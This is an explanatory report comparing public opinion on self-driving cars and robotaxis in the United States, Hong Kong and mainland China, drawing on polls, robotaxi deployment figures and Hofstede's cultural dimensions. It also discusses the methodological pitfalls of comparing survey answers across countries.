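# Cultural Differences in How People See and Respond to Autonomous Vehicles in the United States, Hong Kong and Mainland China

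## What do "autonomous vehicle" and "culture" mean here, and why compare these three places?

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a vehicle that performs the whole driving task itself, at least under set conditions. A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers with no driver at the wheel. Companies now run robotaxis in American and mainland Chinese cities, and Hong Kong is testing them. Years before most people could see an autonomous vehicle, researchers began asking the public whether they would ride in one, whom it should protect in an unavoidable crash, and how a pedestrian can tell what it will do next. The answers vary from country to country, and researchers often attribute the differences to culture.

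The United States, Hong Kong and mainland China are good places to examine that explanation, but only one published experiment, by Ki Joon Kim and Sai Wang, appears to compare all three directly. Other studies cover two of the places or compare one of them with other countries, so a three-way comparison has to combine results from separate studies.

### Levels of automation

SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may sound a warning or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both, but at these levels the human remains the driver and must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and a human must take over when the car signals for it. A Level 4 car, such as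 a robotaxi, needs no human to fall back on as long as it stays within the streets, speeds and weather it was designed for. A Level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere a competent human could.

The important difference is whether a person still supervises the car. Someone using a driver aid can catch its mistakes and usually gets the blame for a crash, both legally and socially. Nobody on board a robotaxi supervises it, so riders have to decide whether to trust the machine as a whole, and blame has to fall on the manufacturer, the operator or the regulator. The ethical questions change too. A human driver mostly reacts in the last second before a collision, whereas a company writes its software months ahead, so it makes some sense to ask the public what the software should do.

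People outside the car also lose the ability to communicate with a driver. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how pedestrians and vehicles interact, notes that drivers use eye contact, gestures and voice to settle who goes first. Some designers therefore add an external light, display or sound that tells other road users what the car is about to do.

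Everyday terms for these vehicles are less precise than the engineers' scale. For years Tesla sold a system that needs constant supervision as "Full Self-Driving", so an American answering a question about self-driving cars may have a Level 2 car in mind. Hong Kong's Transport Department uses 自動車, roughly "automatic vehicle", while mainland news reports often use 无人车, "vehicle with no person in it", and the two terms could easily bring different images to mind.

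### Where the public could ride in late 2026

The main robotaxi operator in the United States is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026 it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By mid-October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and hail a car (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month the company added nearly 250 square miles of territory in five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). Across all its cities, Waymo has more than 4,000 vehicles and provides over 500,000 rides a week (MATR, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*, 2026).

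Those rides are concentrated in a few areas. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulators' data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That would be up to seven in ten of Waymo's rides nationally. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in San Antonio and Denver. All 14 cities are in seven states. Most people in a nationally representative sample of Americans will therefore never have had a robotaxi drive past their home.

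Mainland China has several large robotaxi operators. Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu, has launched in about 20 mainland cities, including Beijing, Wuhan, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Its rival Pony.ai reported having 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September in a stock-exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Pony.ai's connected service area in Guangzhou had passed 1,000 square kilometres, which the company compares to nearly nine San Franciscos. It also operates in Shenzhen and in Shanghai's Pudong district. A third company, WeRide, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

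Company totals like these overstate what a mainland resident can use. WeRide's vehicles are spread over 13 countries. Apollo Go had grown to 30 cities by October, but according to the third-quarter results summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), these include Dubai, where the service is commercial, and London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is only testing.

Access on the mainland also stopped and started during 2026. On 31 March a system failure in Wuhan, Apollo Go's largest site, left its cars standing in live traffic, some of them on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more and records no injuries. The company suspended its service across the city. Chinese authorities held back robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July, as San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In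 early August 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) listed three Wuhan districts where people could hail the cars again. The return was patchy: FintecDaily found that riders in one district got their trips without trouble while in another, Caidian, orders went unanswered for long stretches. A survey in Wuhan in February and the same survey in May would have reached people in quite different situations. (How people reacted to the cars on their streets is a subject of its own.)

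Hong Kong had no commercial robotaxi service in late 2026, only trials, which had grown quickly from a small base. In August 2024 the government was testing eight vehicles under a HK$127 million initiative, according to PolyU's *Dr Tony Sze Being Interviewed by Hong Kong Economic Times* (2024). Baidu received the city's first pilot licence that November. By 23 July 2026 the Transport Department had issued eight licences covering 65 vehicles, and the trials had logged more than 240,000 kilometres, as 譚 reported in *香港運輸署批准機場島進行無人駕駛測試* (2026). Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or some 370,000 a day, which is more than Hong Kong's trials had logged in total by 23 July.

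The trials also differ from a robotaxi service. 香港中通社's *香港自動駕駛測試里數破24萬公里* (2026) quotes an official who rates the technology as Level 4, but on most routes a backup operator still sits in the car. *Hong Kong ramps up autonomous vehicle tests* (Lam, 2026) describes a 50 km/h speed limit and a rule that the operator must drive manually once the car leaves its approved route. On Airport Island, however, the department approved tests with nobody on board from late July, provided the cars carry an extra sign announcing a driverless test.

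Ordinary Hong Kong residents have had a few chances to ride in autonomous vehicles. On 21 October, people could take a free ride of about 15 minutes from the Yat Tung housing estate in Tung Chung, according to 中国新闻网's *香港民众试乘自动驾驶车辆* (2026). Xinhua's *Hong Kong issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicle trial* (2026) describes a plan for four cars to run between the high-speed rail terminus at West Kowloon and the nearby Airport Express station. The railway company MTR began testing that link without passengers on 19 August and plans to open it in the second quarter of 2027, according to 譚's *港鐵西九龍“鐵空聯運”自動車測試啟動* (2026).

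### National culture, individualism and collectivism

Survey researchers usually use "culture" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean the values and expectations that are more common in one country than in another. The most influential definition comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who called culture "the collective programming of the mind" that separates one group from another. He compared country averages from questionnaires that IBM had given its employees around the world in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and identified a handful of dimensions on which countries differ.

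Research on self-driving cars relies most on the dimension of individualism versus collectivism, the degree to which people put their own goals before the group's. In Hofstede's account, people in an individualist society look after themselves and their immediate families, and have loose ties to others. People in a collectivist society belong from birth to strong groups that protect them in return for loyalty. The index itself comes from a survey in which IBM asked its employees how much they valued various features of a job. A country scored as more individualist if its employees stressed personal time, freedom and challenge, and as more collectivist if they stressed training, good physical conditions and the full use of their skills. Hofstede reasoned that the first set expresses independence from the employer, while the second consists of things the employer provides.

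On Hofstede's original individualism index, which runs from roughly 0 to 100, the United States scored 91, the highest of any country, and Hong Kong scored 25. Mainland China was not in the IBM data, and Hofstede later estimated its score at 20. Most papers quote these scores when they describe Americans as individualist and Chinese respondents as collectivist.

In late 2023 the consultancy that publishes the scores, now named The Culture Factor, replaced the individualism figures, drawing on newer research by Michael Minkov, a former collaborator of Hofstede's. The United States now scores 60, Hong Kong 50 and mainland China 43. The order is the same, but the gap between the United States and the mainland has shrunk from 71 points to 17, and the gap between the United States and Hong Kong from 66 to 10. The newer index uses different questions and samples, so the change doesn't show that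 Americans have become less individualist. But a paper that assumes a large difference between the United States and Hong Kong based on the old scores of 91 and 25 would have much less support for that assumption under the new ones.

Country scores also describe countries, not individuals. Many Americans put family obligations first, and many people in Shanghai do not. Careful studies therefore measure each respondent's collectivism by asking whether they agree or disagree with a set of statements, then check whether it accounts for the regional gap. This is a test of mediation, in which one variable has its effect through another.

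### What Hong Kong adds to the comparison

The United States and mainland China differ in values, but also in political system, courts, news media, income, city layout and road behaviour, so a gap in survey answers could come from any of these. Including Hong Kong helps separate some of these causes. Most of its people are ethnically Chinese, around three in ten were born on the mainland, and family traditions overlap heavily with those across the border in Guangdong. But it was a British colony until 1997, it kept common-law courts under "one country, two systems", and its residents use Google, YouTube and Facebook, which the mainland authorities block.

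| | United States | Hong Kong | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (approx.) | 340 million | 7.5 million | 1.4 billion |
| Legal tradition | Common law | Common law | Civil law, socialist system |
| Traffic keeps to the | Right | Left | Right |
| Hofstede individualism, original | 91 | 25 | 20 (estimate) |
| Hofstede individualism, revised 2023 | 60 | 50 | 43 |
| Robotaxis for the public, late 2026 | Commercial, 14 Waymo cities | Trials only | Commercial, many large cities |

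If people in Hong Kong answer much like mainlanders despite their different institutions, shared heritage is a plausible explanation. If they answer much like Americans, heritage alone cannot be the reason, and law or media seem more likely.

Comparing Hong Kong with the other two places is far from a controlled experiment. Public transport carries about nine in ten daily passenger trips in Hong Kong, so many respondents do not drive, and a question about buying a self-driving car means little to them. The risks of walking also differ across the three places. Wang and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures in which pedestrians made up 26.1% of road deaths in China in 2013, against 16.1% in the United States. People in Hong Kong have also had less exposure to robotaxis than people in the United States and the mainland, so a recent gap between Hong Kong and the mainland might reflect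 only whether respondents have seen driverless cars. Apollo Go launched only in 2021, and before 2020 hardly anyone in any of the three places could hail a driverless car, so differences in surveys from before then must have some other source.

Which side of the road traffic uses is a smaller difference, but it can still spoil a study. Traffic keeps left in Hong Kong and right in mainland China and the United States. A pedestrian stepping off a Hong Kong kerb looks right first, and any driver sits on the right-hand side of the car. Baidu advertised its Airport Island test as the world's first fully driverless test on public roads with left-hand traffic, according to Global Times' *World's first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026). If an experimenter films a crossing scene in Shenzhen or Phoenix and shows it in all three places, only the Hong Kong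 participants will have to judge a car coming from the side they don't expect.

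## How far do opinions of self-driving cars differ between the three places?

In general opinion surveys that questioned both groups, mainland Chinese have been more positive about self-driving cars than Americans, usually by about 30 percentage points. People in Hong Kong are much closer to Americans in their views, and on several questions they are more reluctant than Americans. But the surveys that asked the same question in more than one of these places mostly date from 2017 to 2019. Newer figures come from separate polls with different wording, so the size of the gap in 2026 is unclear, though its direction is fairly clear.

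### Americans in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% very or extremely comfortable. Only 5% had ever taken such a ride. Of those who had, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. A good ride may well make people more comfortable, but people who already like driverless cars are also more likely to ride in one, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

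*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), by the consumer-research company JD Power, found similar opinions among 2,898 vehicle owners surveyed online in April 2026. Fewer than one in four were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle. Trust varied by task, with 54% having high trust in a self-driving car picking up food and 31% in one transporting children. The share who correctly identified full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58%, but the remaining respondents, about two in five, may have been rating something closer to a driver aid.

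The polling company YouGov asked a softer question and got slightly warmer answers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 adult citizens in the first week of May, 32% were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 61% were not. In another wave of the poll, 25% said they would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 80% in a car with a person driving. Answers were no warmer when YouGov asked 1,002 adults specifically about driverless taxis. Only 22% trusted them a great deal or a fair amount, and 78% would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience.

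In January 2025, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, surveyed just over 1,000 drivers and found that 61% were afraid of self-driving vehicles (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Only 13% would trust one to carry them (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), so about a quarter were neither afraid nor trusting.

Living among robotaxis doesn't seem to have changed many minds in Los Angeles County, where Waymo has hundreds of cars on the road. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents there between 20 February and 10 May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most residents were sceptical of the cars' safety and that 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service, about the same as Pew's national figure.

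Between an eighth and a third of Americans give a favourable answer, depending on the wording of the question, so comparing a single American percentage with a single Chinese one can be misleading.

### Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Wuhan

The newest figures for Hong Kong come from October 2022, when a City University of Hong Kong (CityUHK) team led by Christine Huang Yi-hui surveyed 2,635 residents of Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The team released the results in December 2024, together with those of a later survey in Wuhan. In Hong Kong, 48.8% believed that autonomous vehicle technology was safe and 49.2% would be willing to use it in the future. In Shenzhen, both figures were 93.5%.

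Shenzhen is less than half an hour from central Hong Kong by high-speed train, yet the gap of almost 45 points between them is larger than most surveys find between China and the United States. In the best-known of those comparisons, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland surveyed about 1,000 licensed drivers each in China, Germany and the United States through an online panel in September 2017 (*TUV Rheinland Releases Wide-Ranging Study on Global Consumer Perception*, 2018). Some 63% of the Chinese drivers and 34% of the Americans believed driverless cars would increase road safety, a gap of 29 points.

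The two gaps don't measure the same thing, though. TÜV Rheinland asked drivers whether the roads would become safer than they are now. CityUHK asked residents, drivers or not, whether the technology is safe. Someone could easily think that a driverless car is safe enough to ride in and still doubt that it beats a careful human. (Whether percentages from different places are comparable at all is the subject of the next section.)

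Chance can't explain the difference between Hong Kong and Shenzhen, since random error would be about three points either way in each city if CityUHK split its sample roughly evenly. A bigger worry is that the university didn't release its recruitment method or exact questions. It is also unusual for people anywhere to agree almost unanimously about a new technology. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, interviewers asked people around the world, "Would you feel safe being driven in a car without a human driver". Lloyd's Register Foundation reported in *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe* that 27% said yes and 65% said no, and that even in the most trusting country only about 45% said yes, less than half of Shenzhen's figure. Shenzhen is a rich city with a large technology industry, so its residents shouldn't stand in for the mainland as a whole.

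CityUHK also asked which features of an autonomous vehicle mattered most. In Hong Kong, 25.0% picked the ability to cope with complex terrain and traffic, and 22.75% picked a low failure rate. Both priorities make sense in a city with steep, narrow and crowded streets, where almost nobody had yet seen the cars operating.

The Wuhan survey, conducted in September 2024, covered 1,163 residents' views of autonomous taxis, which Apollo Go was already running there in large numbers. Residents rated the taxis highest for efficiency (92.3%) and ease of use (91.9%), while fewer (79.8%) were satisfied with their safety. Support for rules was higher than satisfaction with safety. Clear government regulations were wanted by 94.1%, and 91.7% wanted dedicated lanes for autonomous vehicles. In addition, 86.5% thought the taxi company should be responsible for accidents its vehicles cause.

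The difference between 93.5% in Shenzhen and 79.8% in Wuhan doesn't show that people like self-driving cars less once they share the streets with them. The surveys took place two years apart in different cities, and one covered the technology in general while the other covered a particular service. The Wuhan survey also predates the system failure of March 2026.

The book chapter *Chinese People's Preferences for Automated Vehicle Designs* (June 2025) also reports survey findings from Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Because the cities are the same, it may draw on the October 2022 data, but its entry in City University's research catalogue gives no sample size or fieldwork date that would confirm this. Until it is clear whether it does, it would be a mistake to count the chapter as a second, independent finding.

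### The one poll of all three places

Besides Kim and Wang's experiment, one opinion poll covered all three places. Kennedys, a law firm that mostly defends insurance claims, commissioned the research agency Cicero to run it for *The future of transport* (2019). Cicero questioned about 6,000 adults online in Australia, mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States between 31 March and 3 June 2019, an average of about 1,000 per place.

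| Share of respondents who ... | Mainland China | Hong Kong | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| support partly automated vehicles | 75% | 81% | 48% |
| support fully autonomous vehicles | 63% | 34% | 32% |
| would be comfortable owning a driverless car | 66% | 19% | 28% |
| are comfortable with driverless taxis | 55% | 15% | 25% |
| are comfortable driving among driverless vehicles | 60% | 17% | 25% |
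| want motorists to be able to take control | 89% | 79% | 87% |
| support Level 4 or 5, after reading definitions | 25% | 29% | 17% |

On driverless taxis, the mainland is 30 points ahead of the United States and 40 points ahead of Hong Kong. Respondents in all three places answered the same question in the same weeks, so the finding that the mainland differs more from Hong Kong than from the United States doesn't rest on comparing CityUHK's question with TÜV Rheinland's. The finding also holds for owning a driverless car, where the mainland differs from Hong Kong by 47 points and from the United States by 38.

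Opinions in Hong Kong also depend far more than the others on whether a person stays in charge. Respondents there were the most favourable to partly automated vehicles, but their support was 47 points lower for fully autonomous ones, compared with drops of 12 points on the mainland and 16 in the United States. Hong Kong's support was close to the mainland's for partial automation but below that of the United States for full autonomy.

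The mainland's lead disappears in the last row of the table, where Kennedys briefly described the SAE levels to respondents and asked which they supported. Only 25% of mainland respondents chose Level 4 or 5, slightly fewer than in Hong Kong. Support for Level 5, which Kennedys defined as having no human override, was 4% on the mainland and 3% in the other two places. Part of the fall must come from the format, because a person who picks Level 3 as the best option might still be content with Level 4. But 63% can hardly have been thinking of a car that no human can take over, since 89% of the mainland sample wanted motorists to be able to take over. Much of the enthusiasm seems to be for a car that drives itself but lets a human take control.

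Opponents of full autonomy also differed in their reasons. Fear for people's safety was the most common in the United States (68%) and Hong Kong (66%), but was less common on the mainland (47%). In the United States, 61% of opponents trusted a computer's judgement less than a human's, compared with 49% in Hong Kong and 31% on the mainland. American opponents were also more likely to say they enjoyed driving and didn't want a computer to do it for them (51%, against 37% in Hong Kong and 24% on the mainland).

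Kennedys' mainland sample overrepresented drivers. 88% of respondents held a driving licence, while China had about 435 million licensed drivers among 1.4 billion people. The online panel also missed people without internet access. In the World Risk Poll, these people were at least nine percentage points less likely to feel safe in a self-driving car than people with access, at every level of education. The true mainland figures in 2019 were therefore probably lower than those in the table, and the gaps somewhat smaller.

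### Has the gap between Americans and mainland Chinese changed?

Surveys have compared opinions in the United States and China since at least 2014, when Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan found that Chinese respondents were more positive than Americans. In a 2017 TÜV Rheinland survey, 24% of Chinese drivers expected fully driverless cars to make the roads less safe, compared with nearly half of American drivers. The survey also found that 71% of the Chinese drivers trusted manufacturers to protect the cars against unauthorised access, compared with 41% of the Americans.

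In a survey Ford published in December 2017, 83% of Chinese adults and 50% of American adults agreed with the statement "I am hopeful about the future of autonomous vehicles," according to the news site Quartz. In 2019 the Capgemini Research Institute, part of a consultancy, surveyed more than 5,000 people in several countries. More than half of the Chinese respondents and just over a third of the Americans felt positive about the cars, according to Transport Topics' *Chinese Eager for Self-Driving Future; Americans Not So Sure, Survey Shows*.

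The gap was 29 points in TÜV Rheinland's survey, 33 in Ford's and 31 on Kennedys' question about full autonomy. Approval levels varied with the wording, as one would expect, but the gap between the two countries hardly changed. This is decent evidence that a real and sizeable difference existed in the late 2010s and that it changed little between 2017 and 2019.

No pollster seems to have repeated any of these questions in both countries since, but AAA has polled Americans for years. In early 2017, 78% of those it polled were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, as Gajanan reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (2017). The trade magazine Automotive Fleet put the share at 63% late that year and 73% in 2018. It then fell to 54% in 2021, according to the car-pricing site Kelley Blue Book. Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports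 an increase from 55% in the 2022 survey to 68% in 2023. The share fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, about the same as in late 2017.

JD Power's confidence index, scored out of 100, has also changed little. JD Power (2023) reported a score of 37, five points lower than in 2021, and the score was 39 in both 2024 and 2026. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Americans may be warming to the cars. AAA's last two surveys offer slight support for this, with trust rising from 9% to 13%. That is a small rise after eight years in which the technology went from test tracks to half a million rides a week.

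American opinion has ended up close to where it began, so the gap could only have narrowed substantially if mainland opinion had become more negative. The available surveys show no such change before 2025. Nearly 80% of Wuhan residents were satisfied with the safety of their local service in 2024, while most people in Los Angeles County doubted the safety of theirs in 2026, so the gap may even have widened. But one city can't represent the mainland, and nobody has published a national mainland poll from after the Wuhan failure to compare with Pew's.

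Only two survey results are available for Hong Kong. Kennedys found 34% in favour of full autonomy in 2019, and CityUHK found 49% willing to use the vehicles in 2022. Opinion may have improved in those three years, or people may simply agree more readily to "willing to use in the future" than to "support". How Hong Kong compares with the United States is even less clear. CityUHK's 49% is, at face value, about double the share of Americans whom Pew found at least somewhat comfortable in 2026. But Kennedys, which asked the same questions in both places, found Americans more comfortable than Hong Kong people with driverless taxis and with having their own driverless cars.

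### Differences within each place, and the oldest adults

These averages hide a large age gap in the United States, but hardly any in the other two places. In Kennedys' poll, 55% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported fully autonomous vehicles, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. On the mainland the figure was 63% in both age groups, and in Hong Kong it was 32% among the young and 36% among the older group. Young Americans were only eight points behind young mainlanders, and well ahead of young people in Hong Kong. American men were about twice as likely as American women to support full autonomy (43% against 21%), while on the mainland women were slightly more supportive than men (66% against 61%). With perhaps 300 people in each age group, differences of a few points mean little, but the American age gap is far too large to be chance.

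A much larger survey, the International Social Survey Programme, asked adults in 29 countries, "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?", with answers from 0 to 10. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro report that 57% across those countries were uncomfortable (answering 3 or lower), and that the American share was above average. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to driverless cars, robotic surgery and AI's effect on jobs, and the rest was among people in the same country. Mainland China and Hong Kong did not take part. If the mainland is as unusual as it appears in Kennedys' figures, adding it would raise the share of variation between countries.

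In only one comparison, of people aged 85 and over, did the usual direction reverse, with Americans more open to autonomous vehicles than Chinese participants. *Oldest old's travel mode choice and new mobility technology acceptance* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reports on questionnaires and focus groups with 19 people in greater Boston in December 2015 and 30 in Shanghai or the neighbouring province of Zhejiang in August 2018. Ten of the 19 Americans agreed that they would feel comfortable driving an autonomous vehicle. Of the 21 Chinese participants who answered, none showed significant interest, and 13 would have been comfortable driving neither an ordinary car nor an autonomous one. The other nine left the question blank.

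These samples are too small to overturn the national polls, and Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from them. Most participants were healthier, wealthier and better educated than other people their age in the area. The Americans belonged to a standing panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that met every two months to discuss ageing, so they were used to being consulted about new products. They were also more confident with technology in general. Fourteen of the 19 thought they could learn to use new technologies quickly, compared with 3 of the 30 Chinese participants.

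The wording of the question probably weakened the comparison most. The question was about *driving* an autonomous vehicle. Eighteen of the 19 Americans had driven themselves around ten years earlier, and 11 still did. None of the Chinese participants listed driving among the ways they got around, either now or ten years earlier. Most of them now walked or relied on a relative to drive them. For an 87-year-old American who worries about losing her licence, a self-driving car is a way to stay independent. For someone of the same age in Shanghai who has always walked or taken the bus, the question amounts to whether she would like to start driving. She might have been more receptive to a robotaxi, in which she would only be a passenger.

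## Can survey answers from different places be compared?

Poll results depend on people's opinions and on how they choose among the answers offered. If Chinese and American drivers have different ways of choosing, 63% of one group and 34% of the other could say that driverless cars will make the roads safer even though their opinions are the same. Habits such as preferring the middle of a scale look too weak to explain the gaps in the polls. Differences in how safe a car has to be before people call it safe could be large enough to explain the gap between mainland Chinese and Americans, but nobody seems to have measured them for self-driving cars.

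### How researchers build a cross-national survey

Researchers draw a probability sample by choosing people at random from a list of addresses or phone numbers that covers nearly everyone, which is how Pew recruits its American panel. Many commercial polls about self-driving cars instead use online panels, whose members signed up to fill in questionnaires, usually for small rewards. A polling firm can set quotas for age, sex and region within such a panel, but the sample still leaves out people who never joined, such as those without internet access.

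Each language needs its own version of the questions. In back-translation, one translator puts the English questionnaire into Chinese, another who hasn't seen the English turns the Chinese back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. This catches outright errors, but it is less likely to catch correct translations that bring different things to mind. For example, a fluent translator may well turn both Hong Kong's "automatic vehicle" and the mainland's "vehicle with no person in it" into "self-driving car". Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, got round the problem by having a bilingual team write the questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese at the same time, so there was no original to translate.

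Respondents can misinterpret a survey question even when it is translated accurately. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, tested a health question about someone able to run 20 km. Some respondents in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar, and rated that person less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

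Respondents usually answer on a Likert scale, which has five or seven points running from, say, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Pollsters tend to report the percentage of respondents who chose one of the top points, while academics average several related questions into one score. Some surveys also include vignettes, short scenes that come in versions with different details. Researchers assign the versions at random, so they can estimate the effect of a detail by comparing the versions' average scores. To compare places, researchers weight the sample to resemble the population and adjust for things like age and education.

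### Unlike samples

Kennedys' mainland sample in 2019 contained far too many drivers. A pollster can correct for this by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. But only about 120 of the roughly 1,000 respondents had no licence, and they would have to represent three-fifths of the country's adults. Each would count about 11 times as much as a driver. The weighted results would be only as precise as those from a random sample of about 315 people, and the margin of error would grow from three percentage points to five and a half. Weighting also assumes that non-drivers who join online panels think like non-drivers who don't.

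An unbalanced sample can create a difference between countries by itself. Tolbert and Nojoumian (2026), in *Analysis of Cross-Cultural Trust and Vehicle Operation Metrics for Self-Driving Cars*, questioned 50 people in the United States, 66 in Germany and 41 in Panama. On their 0-to-1 scale of trust in artificial intelligence, the Americans averaged 0.535 and the Germans 0.468. But 68% of the Americans were men, compared with 36% of the Germans, and men scored 0.157 higher than women of the same country, age and education. This imbalance alone would put the Americans about 0.05 ahead, three-quarters of the difference. After the researchers controlled for sex, age and education, the difference was 0.02.

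Such controls can only adjust for things the researchers asked about. Tolbert and Nojoumian didn't ask how long people had been driving, so they couldn't adjust for it. They recruited most of the Americans and Germans through a website for survey-takers, and most of the Panamanians through local contacts who passed the questionnaire on to friends. Friends tend to be alike in ways that questionnaires don't cover.

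### Questions about a ride few people have taken

Few survey respondents have ridden in a driverless car, so most are judging one they imagine. What they imagine depends partly on the survey's wording. For example, Kennedys found that enthusiasm fell among respondents in mainland China after they read what the levels of automation meant.

People are also poor at predicting their own reactions. In an experiment by Basu and colleagues, which Tolbert and Nojoumian describe, drivers said they would want a self-driving car to drive as they do. But in a simulator, they preferred a style much more cautious than their real driving, believing it was their own.

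Local experience with autonomous vehicles differs, so a rider in Wuhan may answer from memory while a resident of Hong Kong relies on news reports. Researchers should at least ask whether each person has ridden in one, and compare people with similar experience. Where robotaxis already run, researchers can ask passengers the same questions before and after a first ride, or count how often people choose a robotaxi over a taxi with a driver at the same price.

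### Response styles in Chinese and American respondents

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Two styles, choosing the midpoint and avoiding the ends of the scale, come up repeatedly in comparisons of East Asians and North Americans.

Chen and colleagues counted how often 16- and 17-year-olds chose the midpoint and the extremes of seven-point scales. The sample included 1,357 students in Taipei and 2,174 in the Minneapolis area and Fairfax County, Virginia, who answered 57 questions about school and daily life. On average, the Taipei students chose the midpoint 15.0 times and the Americans 11.7 times. The Taipei students chose an extreme 12.4 times and the Americans 15.0 times. Within each group that answered questions on individualism, the more individualist students used the midpoint less and the extremes more, though the correlations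 were weak.

The researchers then checked whether these habits had distorted the results. They merged the seven points into three, which removes any effect of avoiding the extremes, and then dropped the midpoint answers, leaving two categories. Taipei and American students had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions. They still differed on 46 with three categories and on 44 with two. Between Canadians and Americans, whose answers were already closer, the number fell from 27 to 16. Response style is therefore a much more serious problem when interpreting a difference of a few points than a difference of thirty.

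A habit of choosing the midpoint is hard to measure, because people with middling opinions also choose it. In *Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, psychologists first compared answers to a ten-question test of self-esteem. Japanese students chose the midpoint an average of 2.70 times and North Americans of European descent 1.15 times, a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. But the Japanese students also had lower self-esteem scores, close to the midpoint, so the psychologists couldn't tell whether they chose it out of habit or because it matched their opinion. To separate the two, the psychologists gave 75 personality questions to students at the University of British Columbia and kept only the 26 on which students from East Asian and European homes had the same average. The students from East Asian homes still chose the midpoint more often, 4.91 times against 3.94, but the gap was only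 0.32 standard deviations. Part of the drop may come from the change of sample, since all of these students lived in Canada.

Response styles found among Taipei teenagers in the 1990s or students in Vancouver may not hold for adults in Shenzhen. Researchers can measure response style directly by adding a set of unrelated questions to the survey and counting how often each person chooses the midpoint or an extreme. To identify people who agree with everything, they can also word half of the trust questions so that agreement means distrust.

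### Judging oneself against compatriots

People judge themselves against those around them, which can make survey answers from different places hard to compare. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, by Heine, Lehman and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one where men average 5 feet 8 inches and another where they average 6 feet. A man of 5 feet 9 in the first country will call himself fairly tall, and a man of 5 feet 11 in the second will call himself fairly short. A survey that asked both men to rate their height would rank them in the wrong order. The paper calls this the reference-group effect, and it is worst where countries really do differ in the trait being measured.

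Heine and colleagues focused on the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure collectivism. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but the usual rating scales didn't show it. When the researchers changed the group with which people compared themselves, the expected difference grew. Heine and colleagues also cite Peng, Nisbett and Wong, who found that Chinese and American respondents' ratings of values bore almost no relation to experts' predictions, while their answers to concrete scenarios about the same values did match.

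Kusano and Jami (2025) disagree in *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, which uses two large international surveys in which people place themselves on a social scale. If everyone compared themselves only with their compatriots, they argue, people in poor countries would place themselves as high as people in rich ones. Instead, people in richer countries consistently placed themselves higher, and the correlation with national income was strong. This rules out the extreme form of the effect, but not a weaker form that would shrink the differences between countries without eliminating them. Social class may also be easier to judge in absolute terms than one's own collectivism, since people everywhere see how the rich live.

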